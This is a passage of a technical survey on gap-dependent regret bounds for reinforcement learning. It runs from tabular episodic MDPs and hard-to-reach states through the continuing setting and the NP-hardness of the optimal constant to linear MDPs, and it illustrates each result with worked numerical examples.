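The term for optimal pairs is surprising because playing an optimal action adds no regret, and bandit bounds have no such term. But Simchowitz and Jamieson proved that the regret bounds of all optimistic algorithms for episodic MDPs known at the time need it in some environments. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (Xu, Ma and Du, 2021) explains why with a simplified version of the hard example.

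An episode has two steps. In the starting state, the left door leads to a room where the best action has a mean reward of 0.51. The right door leads to one of 50 other rooms, chosen uniformly at random, where the best action has a mean reward of 0.5. These rewards have noise of variance 1, and the other action in every room gives a reward of 0. The right door therefore has a gap of 0.01, the gaps inside the rooms are about 0.5, and the inverse gaps add up to about 202.

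An optimistic learner estimates the value of the right door by averaging its estimates for the 50 rooms. Random errors in these estimates largely cancel, but the bonuses are all positive, so their average is as large as a typical bonus. The learner keeps choosing the right door until the bonuses have shrunk to about 0.01. If the bonus is √(2 log K / n), this takes 20,000 log K visits to each room, or a million log K episodes in total. At 0.01 per episode, the regret is 10,000 log K.

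A learner could do much better by first finding the good action in each room. About 8 log K tries of a room's bad action are enough to rule it out, with a regret of 4 log K, so the 50 rooms add 200 log K. The right door then behaves like a single bandit arm with mean 0.5. Comparing that mean with 0.51 takes 20,000 log K episodes in total, instead of 20,000 log K per room, and adds another 200 log K of regret. The total regret is 400 log K, 1/25 of the optimistic learner's.

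Xu and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Multi-step Bootstrap (AMB), does this automatically. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every action, and discards an action when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. A state with one action left is "decided". To update the estimate for a state-action pair, AMB adds up the rewards it collects while the path runs through decided states, and uses a stored estimate only for the first undecided state. In the example, once the 50 rooms are decided, their bonuses no longer enter the estimate for the right door.

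AMB also chooses actions differently, playing whichever action it has not discarded that has the widest interval between its bounds. Always playing the action with the highest upper bound would leave the estimates for the others too imprecise to discard them, and Xu and colleagues cite a result that choosing at random can lead to exponentially large regret.

The bound for AMB is of order H⁵ log K times

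Σ over suboptimal pairs of 1/Δ(s, a) + Z_mul / (minimum gap)

plus a smaller term in SA. Z_mul counts only the optimal pairs in states with more than one optimal action, because AMB can never decide such a state. If every state has a unique optimal action, the minimum gap matters only through the pairs that have it. With ties, a binary-tree example shows that the Z_mul term is unavoidable for every consistent algorithm.

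Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) found two errors in this work. AMB limits its estimates to a fixed range in a way that breaks the recursion the proof relies on. The proof also applies a concentration inequality to the two parts of the estimate separately, ignoring that the path leaves the decided states at a random point. Their Refined AMB limits the state values instead and treats the two parts together, which restores a bound of the same form and halves the bonus.

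The paper also reports simulations on random tables, the largest with 15 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, for up to 20 million episodes. Refined AMB had lower regret than AMB, but ordinary optimistic Q-learning had the lowest regret overall. These results don't contradict the lower bound, because a random table rarely looks like the example with 50 rooms. They suggest that the penalty for optimism matters mainly in environments where many states are reached through one nearly optimal action.

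### Small gaps behind large mistakes

A learner may never need to know the best action in a state that it reaches only by mistake. Dann and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded intersection. Steering might slightly reduce the damage from the resulting crash, but a good learner only needs to know that it should stop at the light.

In a two-step example, the safe action in the starting state leads to a state with one action, which gives a reward of 0.501. The risky action leads to a state with two actions, which give rewards of 0.001 and 0. The risky action has a gap of 0.5, and the action with reward 0 has a gap of 0.001. The older bound for StrongEuler includes a term for the 0.001 gap, and includes another for the same gap at every optimal state-action pair.

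Dann and colleagues replace the action gap with the return gap, which also accounts for what the learner has already lost on the way to a pair (s, a). Each policy that can reach (s, a) with at least one mistake, which may be a itself, has an average loss: the expected sum of action gaps up to and including (s, a), conditional on reaching the pair with a mistake, divided by H. The return gap is the larger of the smallest average loss among these policies and the action gap at (s, a). If no policy can reach the pair with a mistake, the return gap is 0 and the pair drops out of the bound.

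| Pair | Action gap | Return gap | Older contribution | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, safe | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Start, risky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| After safe, only action | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| After risky, pays 0.001 | 0 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 4 |
| After risky, pays 0 | 0.001 | 0.2505 | 1,000 | 4 |

Without the variance and the factors of H, the contributions add up to 4,002 in the older bound and about 10 in the new one.

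A direct calculation agrees with the smaller number. If rewards have variance 1, an optimistic learner stops taking the risky action once its upper estimates for both actions behind it fall below 0.501. This takes about 8 log K tries of each, for a total regret of about 8 log K. The learner never finds out which of the two is better, which would take 2 million log K tries. If the gap between them were 1/√K instead of 0.001, the older bound would grow like √K, while the new one would still be logarithmic.

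The improvement comes from the clipping argument. Its proof subtracts a fixed amount from every surplus after the first mistake, but it only needs the total subtracted to be at most half the policy gap. If a policy can reach a pair only after losing 0.5, its policy gap is already large, so the threshold there can be large too. Dann and colleagues also show that the threshold for a suboptimal action can be Δ/4 instead of Δ/(4H). The leading term of the new bound is

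log K × Σ over pairs with positive return gap of σ²(s, a) / (return gap)

up to constants, and it is never worse than the older bound.

The return gap doesn't remove the penalty for optimism. In the example with 50 rooms, the learner reaches each room after a mistake of 0.01, so the return gap of the best action there is 0.005. Together these actions contribute 50 × 1/0.005 = 10,000, the same as the estimate for an optimistic learner. AMB avoids this penalty, but Xu and colleagues' bound still includes terms for small gaps that are reached only after large mistakes. Dann and colleagues expected that their analysis would also improve the bound for AMB.

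They also prove that the penalty can appear when all transitions are deterministic. In one such environment, regret of order log K divided by the gap is achievable, but any optimistic algorithm with failure probability δ has expected regret of order S log(1/δ) divided by the gap.

### Variance and the unmatched term

The factors of H in these bounds depend on how much randomness there is. In the StrongEuler bound, H³ is H times the largest possible variance σ² at a single state-action pair, which is of order H². But the variance can't be that large at every step, because under an optimal policy the variances along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward. That variance is at most H²/4 if the total reward lies between 0 and H.

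Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, use this for MVP, an optimistic algorithm that estimates transition probabilities. They define W as the largest expected sum of σ² over an episode, given that the episode passes through a particular state at a particular step. The maximum is over all policies, states and steps. With high probability, the regret is at most of order log K times

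Σ over suboptimal pairs of min(H² log K, W)/Δ + Z min(H², W)/(minimum gap) + S A H⁴ max(S, H)

For 10-step episodes, the factor in front of the inverse minimum gap falls from 1,000 to at most 100.

The proof for suboptimal pairs bounds each gap without clipping. Whenever the learner plays a suboptimal action, the gap is at most the expected sum of the surpluses from that step on. Summing this over all plays bounds the number of tries n by a term that grows like √n, which limits how large n can be. To remove the factor of H, Chen and colleagues first multiply each gap by the variance at its pair, so that the noisiest pairs count most.

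There is also a proven lower bound of order log K × Σ min(H², W)/Δ, which matches the term for suboptimal pairs up to logarithms. In the construction used to prove it, the process waits in a state with no rewards and at each step has a small chance of moving to a decision state. There the learner chooses between actions that lead to a large reward with probability about one half.

Suppose H = 10, the chance of moving is 1 in 1,000 per step, the reward is 10, and the actions' probabilities of success differ by 0.01. The gap is then 0.1 and the variance at the decision state is 25. Ruling out the worse action takes about 5,000 log K tries, which adds about 500 log K to the regret for each step at which the decision can occur. The expected sum of variances over an episode is only about 0.5, because the process rarely reaches a decision state. A bound based on that expected sum would be far too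 small, so W must be conditional on reaching the state.

The rare decision states matter much less over an ordinary number of episodes. After a million episodes, the learner has reached the decision at a given step about 1,000 times, so its regret there is at most about 100. The logarithmic regime starts only after tens of millions of episodes.

The upper and lower bounds still differ in the term with the minimum gap. The upper bound has Z min(H², W)/(minimum gap), where Z is the number of optimal pairs, while the lower bound from Simchowitz and Jamieson is of order S/(minimum gap) and applies only to optimistic algorithms. Z can be much larger than S when many actions tie, and no lower bound shows that this term must also grow with the variance.

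*Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, October 2026) gives a variance-aware bound for Q-learning that uses the individual gaps. It analyses UCB-Bernstein+, which bases its bonus on the observed variance of the next state's estimated value, whereas earlier proofs relied on bonuses that depend only on the number of tries. To handle the new bonus, the proof compares the estimates with artificial values that are at most β above the true ones, where β appears only in the analysis. The bound contains H³(σ² + β²)/Δ for each suboptimal pair, with σ² the largest variance at that step, and an additive term of order H⁶SA/β.

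If all transitions are deterministic, σ² is 0 and β can be small. The bound then grows only as the inverse cube root of the minimum gap, so a gap 1,000 times smaller makes the bound about 10 times larger. In simulations of up to 2 million episodes on random tables with up to 15 states and 10 actions, UCB-Bernstein+ had the lowest regret of four optimistic Q-learning algorithms.

In noisy environments, σ² can be of order H², and the factor in front of the inverse gaps for UCB-Bernstein+ is then H⁵ again. For MVP this factor is at most H², up to logarithms. However, when there are more states than steps, the start-up regret of MVP grows with S², while that of UCB-Bernstein+ grows linearly in S.

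## Environments where some states are hard to reach

In an ergodic environment, a learner can test an action in any state by waiting until it arrives there. In many other environments, an optimal policy never visits some states. To test an action in one of those states, the learner has to deviate from the optimal policy, and it loses reward on the way.

### A tree with 2,048 endings

Xu, Ma and Du built an example that Tirinzoni and colleagues later analysed in full. An episode has 10 steps and starts at the root of a binary tree with 1,023 states. At each of the first nine steps, the learner goes left or right. At the tenth, it is at one of the 512 leaves and picks one of four actions. The learner knows where each move leads but not the mean rewards at the leaves. These are all 0 except for one action at the leftmost leaf, which has a mean of ε. Rewards are Gaussian with variance 1.

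Only 12 actions have a positive gap, and each of those gaps is ε. They are the nine right turns along the leftmost path and the three wrong actions at the leftmost leaf. Every action off that path has a gap of 0, because once the learner has left the path, its actions no longer affect its expected return.

If the learner could start an episode in any state, it could test the actions at the other 511 leaves without regret. Only the 12 actions with positive gaps would add regret. Each needs 2 log K / ε² tries at a loss of ε per try, so the constant on log K would be 24/ε.

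In the actual tree, an episode ends with exactly one leaf action, and 2,047 of these are wrong. Each wrong action might have a mean just above ε, so the learner has to try each one about 2 log K / ε² times, losing ε each time. The constant is therefore 2,047 × 2/ε = 4,094/ε. Tirinzoni and colleagues give the general lower bound SA/ε, which is 4,092/ε here. In their version the rewards inside the tree are also unknown, so a confusing environment can spread the extra reward over the whole path, and the exact constant rises to about 6,100/ε.

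The bound without travel grows with the depth of the tree, while the true constant grows with the number of states, which is exponentially larger. With ε = 0.1 and a million episodes, the bound without travel gives a regret of about 3,300. The true constant gives 566,000, which is impossible because regret cannot exceed εK = 100,000. The logarithmic regime starts only after about 6.4 million episodes. Before then, testing every ending properly would take up all of the learner's episodes.

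### Exploration that respects the transitions

The lower bound of Tirinzoni and colleagues has the same objective and evidence constraints as the ergodic formula, plus a constraint on travel. If n_h(s, a) log K is the number of times the learner tries action a in state s at step h, this constraint is

Σ over a of n_h(s, a) = Σ over s′, a′ of p(s | s′, a′) n_{h−1}(s′, a′) for every state s and every step h > 1

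The number of visits to a state must equal the number of arrivals there, and at the first step only possible starting states can have visits. A confusing environment now has to match the true one only where optimal play goes, so it may differ in any way at the 511 leaves that optimal play never reaches.

The ergodic proof used the fact that every learner visits every state often. Tirinzoni and colleagues instead use the fact that a consistent learner plays optimal policies in nearly all episodes, so the share of episodes in which it passes through a given state approaches the share under optimal play. This argument needs all optimal policies to visit any given state equally often. The theorem also covers algorithms known only to have regret of order √K, but with half the bound.

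When optimal play reaches every state at every step with positive probability, the travel constraint has no effect. To test an action in a given state, the learner follows an optimal policy everywhere else, so it reaches that state without any loss. The constant is then the same sum over state-action pairs as in the ergodic case, even if some states have several optimal actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues show that without the travel constraint, the formula never gives more than this sum. Any part of the tree's constant above 24/ε is therefore due to that constraint.

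### The same bound, policy by policy

Any set of visit counts that satisfies the travel constraint comes from playing some mix of policies. The problem is therefore equivalent to the minimisation for a finite list of candidates, with episodes in place of steps. Each episode under a policy adds that policy's gap to the regret and yields some expected evidence against each confusing environment. The travel constraint is no longer needed because the transitions already limit where a policy can go.

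The count above was easy to compute because each policy in the tree amounts to one of 2,048 paths, and all but one of these have a policy gap of ε. In general, the policy form is harder to compute because there are far more policies than counts n_h(s, a).

If the learner knows the transitions and the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, the evidence constraints become explicit. For every suboptimal policy π,

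Σ over h, s, a of ρ_h(s, a)² / n_h(s, a) ≤ (policy gap of π)² / 2

where ρ_h(s, a) is again the probability that π takes action a in state s at step h. Divided by log K, the left side is the variance of the learner's estimate of the value of π. The learner thus has to know the value of each bad policy just precisely enough to rule out that it is the best one.

Tirinzoni and colleagues left open how to attain their constant. Dong and Ma's algorithm, which treats a whole policy as one decision, later attained constants of this form in the limit, but with the enormous start-up regret described earlier.

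### When the minimum gap drops out

A small change to the tree removes the minimum action gap from the bound. Suppose one leaf action in the right half of the tree has a mean reward of κ = 0.5, and the rewarding action at the leftmost leaf still has a mean of ε, now one millionth. The best path then leads to the right. The minimum action gap is still ε, because the other three actions at the leftmost leaf have that gap.

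To act optimally, the learner only has to find out that no other path gives a reward of 0.5. It doesn't need to resolve the differences at the leftmost leaf, because an optimal learner never goes there. Tirinzoni and colleagues bound the constant by 12SA/κ, which is about 98,000 here and doesn't depend on ε. If only the leaf rewards are unknown, a direct count gives 2,047 × 2/0.5, or about 8,200. The sum of the inverse action gaps is at least 11/ε, which is 11 million here and grows without limit as ε shrinks.

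The effect isn't confined to lower bounds. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm for episodes, is at most about

4 H⁴ S A log(4SAHK²) / (minimum policy gap)

up to terms that grow more slowly with K. An episode either loses nothing or loses at least the minimum policy gap, so the argument that bounded the bad phases of UCRL2 works for bad episodes as well. The bound is useful only for its dependence on the gap. In the tree with κ = 0.5, the factor in front of the logarithm is about 330 million.

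Such a bound isn't always an improvement, since policy gaps can be much smaller than action gaps when a state is rarely visited.

### Policies as arms that share data

The policy form suggests an algorithm that treats each policy as a bandit arm. A plain bandit algorithm would need separate data for every policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting policies share data. Its environments are trees in which exactly one path leads to each state. A card game against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an example, if the state is everything the player has seen and done so far. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, which in the card game depend on the cards and the opponent.

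A policy's value is the sum of the rewards at the endings it allows, each weighted by the probability of reaching that ending. To estimate the probability of one ending, the learner can use every episode in which its policy was to take the actions that lead there, even if chance took it elsewhere. For example, if the ending is "I bet and the opponent folds", every episode in which the learner's policy was to bet at that point counts as a try, and the estimate applies to all policies that bet there.

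Attempts that miss an ending still provide data about its probability, which solves much of the problem of hard-to-reach endings. When the rewards are known, an ending that the learner never reaches gets a low estimated probability. If the rewards were unknown, the learner would have to reach an ending to learn its reward, which would take a long time for rare endings.

The algorithm, UCB-T, adds to the estimated value of each policy a bonus of √(8 log(1/δ) / (3n)), where n is the number of tries for the least-tried ending the policy allows. It plays the policy with the highest total, which it finds by working backwards through the tree instead of listing the policies. Shah and colleagues prove a logarithmic regret bound with one term for each ending, so the bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. But each term is also multiplied by the total number of endings,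 so the bound grows with the square of that number.

Such a bound is of little use for large games, where the experiments are better evidence. The largest game, a version of tic-tac-toe in which players don't see each other's moves, has about 10 million states for one player and 20 million for the other. In this game, UCB-T had lower regret than the other algorithms with proven guarantees. UCT, a popular tree-search method, did better on smaller games.

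Sharing data doesn't always reduce the number of episodes an algorithm needs. Shah and colleagues also compared a data-sharing algorithm with a plain bandit algorithm at finding a nearly optimal policy in Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game. With three cards and 64 policies, the data-sharing algorithm stopped after 531,000 episodes and the plain one after 114,000. With five cards and 1,024 policies, the data-sharing algorithm stopped after 940,000 episodes and the plain one after 2.1 million.

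### Two loops in the continuing setting

Without episodes, the learner is not returned to a fixed start, so it has to make its own way back after every test. Boone and Maillard explain the consequences with the two linked loops from the opening section, each of which has five states. Rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, and the mean reward is 2 for a step on the inner loop, 1 for a step on the outer loop, and 0 for crossing between loops. To compute a constant, suppose that the learner knows where each action leads but not the mean rewards, and that the crossings connect one junction state on each loop.

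A learner that stays on the inner loop learns nothing about the outer one. In Boone and Maillard's confusing environment, the inner loop is unchanged but the outer loop gives a reward of 2.1 per step. Staying on the outer loop is optimal there, so a consistent learner has to collect log T units of evidence against this environment.

It can only do so by walking around the outer loop, where every state gets the same number of visits. The general rule is visit balance, meaning that a learner enters each state as often as it leaves it. The crossings form a loop too, since the learner could go back and forth between the junctions, and this might pay more than 2 per step as well. The learner therefore has two things to test:

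| Test | Loss | Increase to rule out | Evidence | Number needed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lap of the outer loop | 5 | 1 on each of 5 steps | 2.5 | 0.4 log T | 2 log T |
| One crossing there and back | 4 | 2 on each of 2 steps | 4 | 0.25 log T | 1 log T |

The constant is 3, which gives a regret of about 41 at a million steps.

Without visit balance, the constant would be 0.9 instead of 3. At the junction on the outer loop, the best action is to cross back, and setting off on another lap has a gap of 5, the loss from the whole lap. Each of the other four outer states has only one action, with gap 0. If the learner could try single actions without travelling, it would learn those four rewards exactly at no loss. In a confusing environment, the entire increase of 5 would then have to be on the first step of the lap, where each try gives 12.5 units of evidence. The lap would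 therefore contribute 5/12.5 = 0.4 to the constant, and the crossings, by the same reasoning, would contribute 0.5.

Boone and Maillard give a smaller example with rewards of 0 or 1. In state 1, staying gives an average reward of 2/3, and moving to state 2 gives 1/3. The only action in state 2 leads back to state 1 and gives 2/3. Here visit balance raises the constant from about 1.4 to about 2.6.

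Their theorem holds for every communicating environment and every class. The constant is at least the solution of the ergodic minimisation with visit balance as an extra constraint:

Σ over a of n(s, a) = Σ over x of p(s | x) n(x) for every state s

where n(x) log T is again the number of tries of the state-action pair x. The balance condition is harder to prove here than it looks. It has to hold for the roughly log T exploratory visits, and these are a tiny part of the total, since the learner spends almost all of its T steps on the inner loop. Boone and Maillard therefore merge each optimal region into a single state, so that movement inside it drops out, and show that the remaining visits balance.

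If some optimal policy keeps visiting every state, visit balance has no effect and the ergodic formula applies, even if other policies get stuck in some of the states. Visit balance also has no effect in a bandit where the learner loses a fixed amount of reward each time it changes arms. For the two arms with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the constant is still 4.9, however large that amount is. The learner can make its 49 log T pulls of the worse arm in a few long batches, so its total loss from changing arms grows more slowly than log T.

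### Visiting every optimal region

Now suppose the outer loop also gives a reward of 2 per step, so both loops are optimal. A consistent learner still can't settle on one of them, because the class also contains an environment where the outer loop gives 2.001. Each lap of the outer loop yields only 0.0000025 units of evidence against that environment, so ruling it out takes 400,000 log T laps. Ruling out 2.0001 takes a hundred times as many, and the number grows without limit as the reward gets closer to 2. The learner must therefore visit both loops more often than any constant multiple of log T.

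Boone and Maillard call this co-exploration. They prove that it holds for every state-action pair that some optimal policy keeps using, as long as the class contains environments where that pair has a slightly higher reward. A lap on either loop adds no regret, so co-exploration doesn't appear in the constant. Each crossing adds 2 to the regret, and the learner has to keep crossings rare.

If the learner knows that crossings give no reward, no environment is confusing and the constant is 0. Regret and the number of crossings should then both grow more slowly than log T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) points out that UCRL2 does not achieve this. Its doubling phases make it change loops about log T times in an environment like this one.

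The paper uses a different rule, the square trick. The learner crosses to another optimal region only when the least-visited pair there has fewer visits than the square root of the visits to the least-visited pair in its current region. With two loops, it crosses when the visits to the current loop reach roughly 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then 4 billion. A learner that crosses at every doubling makes about 20 crossings in the first million steps. Over those steps, the two rules differ in regret by only about 30, so the square trick is mainly of theoretical interest.

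### Knowing the transitions

If the learner in the running example instead knows the transitions but has to learn the mean rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, then only action b in state 1 needs testing. Each try gives 0.154 units of evidence, as calculated earlier. The constant is (1/7)/0.154 = 0.93, compared with 12.17 when the learner has to learn the transitions.

When the learner knows the transitions and they are deterministic, every policy ends up repeating a cycle. The cycles behave like bandit arms, except that two cycles may share steps and therefore data. In 2010, Ortner gave a logarithmic-regret algorithm for deterministic environments, which runs in phases like those of UCRL2 and has the same problem with crossings. Tranos and Proutiere proved a lower bound in 2021 and gave algorithms that attain it in a few cases.

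Their bound uses g − r(x), the shortfall in immediate reward, where Boone and Maillard use the action gap. Under visit balance the two give the same total, because the differences in bias cancel around a cycle. In the example with two loops, each of the outer loop's five steps falls short by 1, so a lap falls short by 5, which equals the action gap at the junction.

Saber and colleagues (2024) study environments whose transitions are known but may be random. Boone and Maillard's theorem gives a lower bound for this case. The confusing environments can be sorted by which policy becomes optimal. With known transitions, the gain of a policy is a linear function of the rewards, so finding the closest confusing environment for one policy is a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly.

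Each policy still has its own such problem, and the queue with room for 20 customers has about 2.1 million policies. Saber and colleagues' algorithm considers only policies that differ from the current one in at most k states. For k = 2, that is 231 policies in the queue. This restriction is safe if every suboptimal policy has a better neighbour, which Boone and Maillard note is always true for k = 1 in ergodic environments. The algorithm has logarithmic regret but is not designed to achieve the best constant.

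### How hard the constant is to compute

For ergodic environments with independent entries, the constant splits into one small calculation per state-action pair. For communicating environments, even checking an exploration plan can be infeasible, because it requires deciding whether the class contains an environment with a better gain that the plan gathers too little evidence against. Boone and Maillard prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case.

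The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with a large total value but a small total weight. The environment is a ring with a small group of states for each item, and each environment in the class corresponds to a choice of items. Choosing an item raises the gain according to its value and the evidence according to its weight. A choice with high value and low weight therefore corresponds to a better environment that the plan fails to rule out. With 50 items there are 2^50 environments. A similar construction shows that it is also hard to decide whether the constant is below a given number.

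Both proofs require a class that consists of separate points, because each item is either chosen or not. If the class also contained all mixtures of those points, the knapsack problem would become easy and the argument would fail. Boone and Maillard leave open whether the constant is hard to compute for such convex classes, which include the independent-entries class.

### An algorithm that attains it

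Boone and Maillard conjectured that their lower bound is the best possible and pointed to a preliminary algorithm in Boone's 2024 thesis. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* supplies the proof. Its algorithm, ECoE, has expected regret of the optimal constant times log T, plus terms that grow more slowly. At each decision it checks three things in order:

1. If the evidence against some confusing environment is still below about log t, it takes one step of the exploration policy that looks best for the estimated environment.
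2. If the square trick calls for a visit to another optimal region, it also follows the exploration policy, until it gets there.
3. Otherwise it plays optimal actions at random until it returns to the state where it started.

The theorem assumes rewards of 0 or 1. It also assumes a class of environments whose entries are independent and in which the learner knows the transition probabilities of each state-action pair either completely or not at all, which excludes shared parameters and smoothness. Finally, it assumes an oracle that instantly solves the hard optimisation problems.

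Another reason the constant is hard to estimate from data is that it can jump when the environment changes only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, a change of 0.01 in the rewards raises it from about 1.1 to about 50, because an action that was exactly optimal becomes slightly worse and the learner can no longer take it without incurring regret. No learner can tell the two environments apart quickly. ECoE therefore treats every action whose estimated gap is below a threshold as optimal, and lowers the threshold over time.

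The paper sets this threshold to 1/log log t, which falls so slowly that it is still 0.38 after a million steps. In Boone and Maillard's two-state example, leaving state 1 has a gap of 1/3, so for about 530 million steps ECoE would choose at random between staying and leaving and lose about 1/9 per step. Its regret at a million steps would be about 110,000, while the lower bound formula gives 36. A practical version would need other settings, so the theorem is best read as proof that the lower bound can't be improved.

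No efficient algorithm with the same guarantee appears to be known as of late 2026. Boone and Maillard conjecture that one exists, but they expect co-exploration to add a positive term of order log log T to the regret, whereas the corresponding term in bandits is negative. The square trick is consistent with this, since it makes on the order of log log T crossings and each adds a fixed amount to the regret.

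## Environments linear in known features

The tree with 2,048 endings was slow to learn because any ending could turn out to be the best, whatever the rewards of the others. Suppose instead that the learner knows ten numbers that describe each ending, and knows that the mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same weights for every ending. It then has to learn ten weights instead of 2,048 rewards, and each ending it tries also gives information about the others. Such numbers are called features, and d is the number of features.

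### Two linear classes

In a linear MDP, every state-action pair has a known vector of d features, φ(s, a), and both transitions and rewards are weighted sums of them:

p_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ over i of φ_i(s, a) μ_{h,i}(s′)

r_h(s, a) = Σ over i of φ_i(s, a) θ_{h,i}

The learner knows φ but not μ or θ. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that a table with independent entries is the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA. If the features are nonnegative and add up to 1, each pair's next-state distribution can be a mixture of d unknown distributions in known proportions.

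Each μ_{h,i} can be any distribution over the states, so the number of unknown probabilities still grows with S. The learner doesn't have to estimate them. Substituting the two formulas into the reward plus the expected next value V gives

Q_h(s, a) = Σ over i of φ_i(s, a) w_{h,i}, with w_{h,i} = θ_{h,i} + Σ over s′ of μ_{h,i}(s′) V(s′)

This holds for the value of any policy, so d weights per step are enough.

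In a linear mixture MDP, the learner knows d transition models, and the true model is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) mentions queueing networks with unknown arrival and service rates as an approximate example. The queue with room for 20 customers is an exact example, since its transition model is λ times a model with an arrival at every step plus 1 − λ times a model with no arrivals, where λ is the arrival rate.

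Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR, fits the weights by predicting the value of the next state instead of the next state itself. Suppose each extra customer lowers the value by 1 and service succeeds with probability 0.3. The model with arrivals predicts an average drop of 0.7 and the model without them a rise of 0.3, so the mixture predicts a drop of λ − 0.3. Equating this to the observed drop gives an estimate for λ of 1.3 when the queue grows by one, 0.3 when it stays the same and −0.7 when it shrinks by one. If the true rate is 0.5, these outcomes have probabilities 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, so the estimates average 0.5. In simulations by Ayoub and colleagues, this method needed less data than fitting transition probabilities directly, but only when combined with optimism.

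### One observation, many pairs

Suppose four state-action pairs of a linear MDP have the features (1, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4), and the learner has tried each of the first two 100 times. Its estimate for the even mixture is the average of two independent estimates, so it is as precise as 200 direct tries, although the learner has never tried that pair. In general, the effective number of tries of a pair with features φ is

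m(φ) = 1 / (φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all past tries. (Algorithms also add a small multiple of the identity matrix so that Λ has an inverse from the start.) The table shows what one further try of the even mixture adds:

| Features of the pair | Effective tries before | Effective tries after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 100.25 |
| (0, 1) | 100 | 100.25 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 200 | 201 |
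| (3/4, 1/4) | 160 | 160.64 |

If the outcome of that try is 1 higher than predicted, all four estimates rise by about 0.005. The same try would also inform the estimates for a thousand more state-action pairs with other mixtures of the same two features, with no extra data needed.

In the tabular case, a state-action pair's bonus after m tries is proportional to 1/√m, so its squared bonuses over n tries add up to about log n, up to a constant factor. All SA pairs together contribute at most about SA log n. With d-dimensional features, the corresponding sum over any n tries is at most about 2d log n, however many pairs there are, so d takes the place of SA in regret bounds.

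The running example shows the effect on the regret constant. Its rewards are known, so only the transitions need features:

| Features | d | Regret constant |
|---|---|---|
| One per state-action pair | 4 | 12.17 |
| "In state 1", "in state 2", "playing b" | 3 | 5.07 |
| Proportions of two unknown next-state distributions | 2 | 0 |

With three features, the chance of moving to state 2 is 0.5 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2, and playing b lowers it by 0.1 in either state. The learner estimates the first two probabilities from optimal play. It can measure the effect of b in state 2, where doing so adds less regret, as with the single shared parameter x.

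With two features, each state-action pair mixes two next-state distributions in known proportions, which are 50:50 for a in state 1, 60:40 for b in state 1, 20:80 for a in state 2 and 30:70 for b in state 2. The true distributions are "always go to state 1" and "always go to state 2", but the learner doesn't know this. Playing a in both states gives two equations for the two unknowns, the probability of state 2 under each distribution. Solving them also gives the transition probabilities of b, so no confusing environment exists.

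### Counting episodes by the size of the error

Jin and colleagues gave the standard algorithm for linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB. Like the optimistic algorithms for tables, it works backwards from the last step and plays the action with the highest estimate. For every past visit to step h, it adds the observed reward to the highest optimistic estimate for the state that followed, and it fits weights w_h to these sums by least squares. The optimistic estimate for a pair is then

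Q⁺_h(s, a) = Σ over i of φ_i(s, a) w_{h,i} + β/√m(φ(s, a))

capped at H. Jin and colleagues proved that regret is at most of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithms.

*Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) proves that the same algorithm has logarithmic regret when the minimum gap is positive. The proof fixes a step h and counts the episodes in which the learner's policy, from step h on, falls at least x short of the best possible value. If there are n such episodes, the overestimates in them add up to at least nx, as in the proof for Q-learning.

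They also can't exceed the sum of the bonuses from step h to the end of the episode, apart from a smaller term for random noise. The sum of 1/m over these n episodes is at most about 2d log n at each step. Other episodes in between only add data, so they can't increase it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 1/√m is at most √(2dn log n). Hence

nx ≤ 2βH √(2dn log n), so n ≤ 8β²H²d (log n)/x²

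In LSVI-UCB, β is of order dH, which makes n at most of order d³H⁴/x². Sorting the action gaps into the same doubling layers as for Q-learning gives a total of order d³H⁴/(minimum gap) per step. Over H steps, the regret is at most of order

d³ H⁵ log T / (minimum gap)

For UCRL-VTR, He and colleagues obtain a regret bound of d² H⁵ (log T)³ / (minimum gap). This has one fewer factor of d than their bound for LSVI-UCB because β is smaller by a factor of √d. UCRL-VTR estimates one fixed vector of weights, whereas the regression targets in LSVI-UCB are the algorithm's own value estimates. Those estimates depend on the same data, so the confidence bound has to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce.

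For d = 10, H = 10 and a minimum gap of 0.1, the LSVI-UCB bound is 10⁹ times a logarithm. Regret can't exceed 10 per episode, so the bound is no better than this trivial limit for the first 100 million episodes. The Q-learning bound of order H⁶SA/(minimum gap) is the same size for a table with 100 state-action pairs, so at these values the features improve the guarantee only for tables with more than 100 pairs.

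### Why only the minimum gap appears

In a tabular environment, each suboptimal state-action pair must be tried separately, so the lower bound of Chen and colleagues is a sum of inverse gaps over pairs. When pairs share features, trying one also gives information about others, so such a sum would count the same data many times. For example, with a single state, a million actions, ten features and gaps of 0.5, the inverse gaps add up to about 2 million, while a typical bound for an optimistic linear bandit algorithm, d²/(minimum gap) with d the number of features, is 200 up to logarithms.

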